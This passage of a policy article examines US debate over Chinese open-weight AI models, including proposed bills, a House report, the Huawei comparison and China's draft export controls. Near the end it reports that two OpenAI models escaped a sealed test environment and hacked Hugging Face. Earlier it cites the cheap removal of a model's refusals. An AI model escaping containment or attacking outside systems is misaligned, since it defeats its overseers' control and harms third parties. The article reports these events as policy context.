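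A bill in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would go a little further. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it as H.R. 10152 on August 27, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) says the bill would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps businesses from using American open models and work with developers to fix it. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as data leaks, censorship and help with biological weapons. It would then publish the results, with a comparison of the foreign and American models' cost, adoption and performance.

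The bill doesn't ban any model. The public comparison might even help the Chinese labs, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most tests. The definition of an American model could also be difficult to apply. It covers models that US persons develop and release, and excludes those from companies in adversary countries. Perplexity's version of R1 would be hard to classify, because an American company retrained the model but DeepSeek did nearly all the other work.

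A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the bill on September 1. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) reported this as Congress advancing the bill, and called it a sign of "deep-seated anxiety in Washington". But the bill still needed approval from the full committee, the House, the Senate and the president. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

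The administration also favors open models in its voluntary safety review of new frontier models. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), though officials may add them later (The Daily Signal, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The White House is withholding the seven-page framework in a public-records lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny. The exemption may help American developers release models faster, but it makes little sense on safety grounds because mistakes in published weights are the hardest to undo.

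### Restrictions so far

Most American bans cover government devices, and the first came within weeks of R1's release. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, 2025, and New York and Virginia did so in February. Australia and Taiwan also barred it from government systems. These orders were mainly a response to DeepSeek's app, which sends user data to China. The Defense Department and some other federal agencies have since banned Chinese models from their systems.

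Members of both parties have wanted a general federal ban since 2025. That April, a bipartisan House report suggested stopping federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. Under the bill, agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use models from companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, MeriTalk reported. Moolenaar was still calling for a ban in November 2026.

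Trade blacklists have done little to stop Chinese open-weight releases. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, and the company published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could also sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Officials had not done so by mid-November, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post.

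Sanctions on a lab wouldn't remove the copies of its models already in use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the chips a lab needs to train its next model and the hosting providers that serve its current one.

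The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure that would require American companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would change little for Airbnb, whose use of Qwen is already well known. It would matter more for products like Cursor's Composer 2, whose maker had not advertised its Chinese origin, but officials would have no easy way to find companies that did not disclose their use.

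### The House report of November 2026

*Beijing's AI Playbook* is the November 20, 2026 report of a joint investigation by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar. They began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added DoorDash in July. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they investigated partly to judge whether American policy leaves companies with a choice between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

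All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen also used classified briefings, closed-door meetings with agencies and researchers, and consultations with American AI developers. The company records are good evidence of how Airbnb and DoorDash use the models. Claims that rest on the AI developers or the report's classified annex are harder to judge, because the developers compete with the Chinese labs and outsiders cannot read the annex. Another source is a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge.

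The report has twelve recommendations. The main ones are:

- **Federal contracts:** Keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers.
- **Sensitive infrastructure:** Bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
- **Disclosure:** Create a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains.
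- **American alternatives:** Start a national initiative to build open-weight models.

The rule on contract work could apply much more broadly than a ban on government devices. If it covers the tools a contractor's programmers use, a company could break it by using Composer 2 on one federal project. The bill of materials is easier to defend because Cursor's customers would have learned from it that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. If researchers found a flaw in a Chinese base model, companies could also quickly check which of their products contained it.

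Some of the evidence in the report has little to do with these bans. The chairmen cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the fall, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also report that it cost only about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from around 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Both are good reasons to worry about open weights, but a rule for federal contractors wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads DeepSeek. The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses are more relevant.

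According to IANS, the committees also found that a Chinese military cyber-training center had asked suppliers to integrate DeepSeek, and that the military sought models from four Chinese developers for another project, on a network cut off from the internet. The committees note that American companies use some of the same model families. The military's interest shows that it values the models, but it isn't evidence that a copy of Qwen on an American server is unsafe.

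Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. Their proposals may survive, since Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, co-sponsored the earlier ban. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

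### Are Chinese models like Huawei equipment?

The chairmen's main historical comparison is with Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress first paid for replacements in December 2020, and the program grew to about $5 billion. The chairmen see the same pattern in DJI's drones, which police departments and power companies had come to rely on before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

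Chinese AI models are spreading for the same reasons. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. The chairmen were more sympathetic in their letter to DoorDash, acknowledging that companies may choose the models for their low cost, performance and customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

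But network equipment, unlike downloaded weights, still depends on its maker after it is installed. A phone company needs Huawei's spare parts and software updates for as long as it uses the equipment. Huawei could use a malicious update to spy on the network or shut it down, and the network would slowly fail if Huawei stopped providing parts and updates. Weights are a fixed file, so Moonshot can't change or switch off a copy of Kimi on an American server, and the copy keeps working even if Moonshot goes bankrupt or Beijing bans exports.

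Replacing a model is also usually easier than sending crews to take radios off towers, as DoorDash's estimates suggest. A company has to test the new model, rewrite some instructions and perhaps repeat its fine-tuning.

The comparison works better for a lab's own API, which the lab controls. It also partly works for future versions of Kimi, which Moonshot or the Chinese government could withhold from a company that has built its products around the model. But the company could keep running the old version while it looked for a replacement, and for coding it could now use Ergo.

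The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than radio equipment on cell towers. The Huawei experience is therefore a good argument for recording where models come from and for strict rules on Chinese APIs, but a weaker one for banning weights that run on American machines.

### China's draft export controls

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three months later, on October 16, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft treats the ways a model can reach foreign users differently:

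| How the technology leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A website, app or API | Not covered |
| Weights or papers that are already public | Exempt |
| A new open-source release of a listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| A restricted model deployed on servers abroad | Covered |

The exemption protects everyone who already uses a Chinese open-weight model. But a new model isn't public until the lab publishes it, so a lab could need permission for each release that involves a listed technology. Simplified licensing presumably means less paperwork and a quicker answer than for other exports, but the ministry could still refuse. American developers don't face this step because US export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain, so Amazon, for example, needed no license to publish Ergo.

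The rule's effect depends on how long approval takes. Moonshot already waited twelve days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, so a review of a week or two would change little. A review of several months would eliminate much of the Chinese lead, since Kimi is only about three months ahead of Ergo.

The draft also gives labs a reason to keep models closed, because they could sell access through an API without a license. Closing them would undercut the open-source policy Xi supports and leave American customers with only the service that sends their data to China.

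Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Kotasthane and colleagues had expected Beijing to start limiting the most capable models around late 2028, but the draft would give it the legal means to do so well before then.

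### What the United States should do

The House chairmen want to restrict Chinese models. Their best argument is that rules would be far less disruptive before the country depends on Chinese labs than after. Each company that adopts a Chinese model makes a reasonable decision for itself, but together these decisions could create that dependence. But restrictions would force customers to pay more or accept a weaker model. A contractor that had to switch from Kimi to Ergo, for example, would get a model that is somewhat worse at difficult command-line work.

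Others would rather outcompete the Chinese labs with American open models. Lambert and Zuckerberg favor this approach, which is also in the AI Action Plan that Dean Ball helped draft as a White House adviser. If an American model is as good and as cheap, companies will choose it without a ban, and so will foreign customers, whom American law can't order to stop using Qwen. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that people will use open-weight models whatever Washington does, so the US government should make developing safer ones a national priority.

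Much of the industry agrees. On July 24, 2026, 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Their letter, published by Microsoft (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet.

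Many of the signers also have something to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computers to run models. Constantin reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that OpenAI signed only after the launch and that Anthropic and Google were not among the original signers. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported similar calls in September.

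Supporters of American open models disagree about how to get them. Lambert wants a well-funded lab devoted to open models, while Zuckerberg wants fewer restrictions on distillation and training data. The leading labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against distillation and other threats. Gupta, Fuller and Speer's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, proposes granting that protection if the labs release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

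This proposal addresses the main obstacle, which is that the companies with the best models have little reason to publish them. Its effect would depend on the delay between a model's release and its opening. In early December, Claude Fable 5 was about six months old and level with Ergo on the Progress Index, so opening it would have added little to what Amazon had already released. To match Kimi, Anthropic would have had to open Fable 5.1, which was only three months old. A lab earns much of a model's revenue in its first months, so it might decide that antitrust protection wasn't worth the loss.

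A third option is to rely on closed frontier models, which is roughly what the United States has done so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open source a "red herring" in a 2025 interview, arguing that what counts is how good a model is. Closed American models are still ahead and earn far more than Chinese ones, and their developers can monitor users and give defenders a head start. But in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Williams (2026) warns that this approach could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Much routine work doesn't need the best model, and the American order of June 2026 showed foreign customers that they could lose access to it.

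Closed models aren't always under control either. The Daily Signal reported that in July 2026 two leading OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between July 9 and 13. OpenAI could at least shut them down, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published.

Some researchers want the United States and China to cooperate on safety. In July 2025 a group of American, Chinese and other scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Shanghai and called for internationally agreed limits on dangerous AI behavior. Open weights strengthen their case because a model published in one country can be downloaded in the other the same day, so neither government can protect its people by regulating only its own labs. The two countries would need little trust to agree that, before publishing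 a model, labs should test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. China's safety framework already warns about that danger.

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24, 2026. Before the meeting, the Associated Press predicted that any AI agreement would be superficial but might be a start. Serious testing would be hard to arrange, because each side would worry about revealing what its models can do and neither could easily check the other's results. The United States would also find it awkward to ask Chinese labs for pre-release tests while its own voluntary review exempts American open-weight models.
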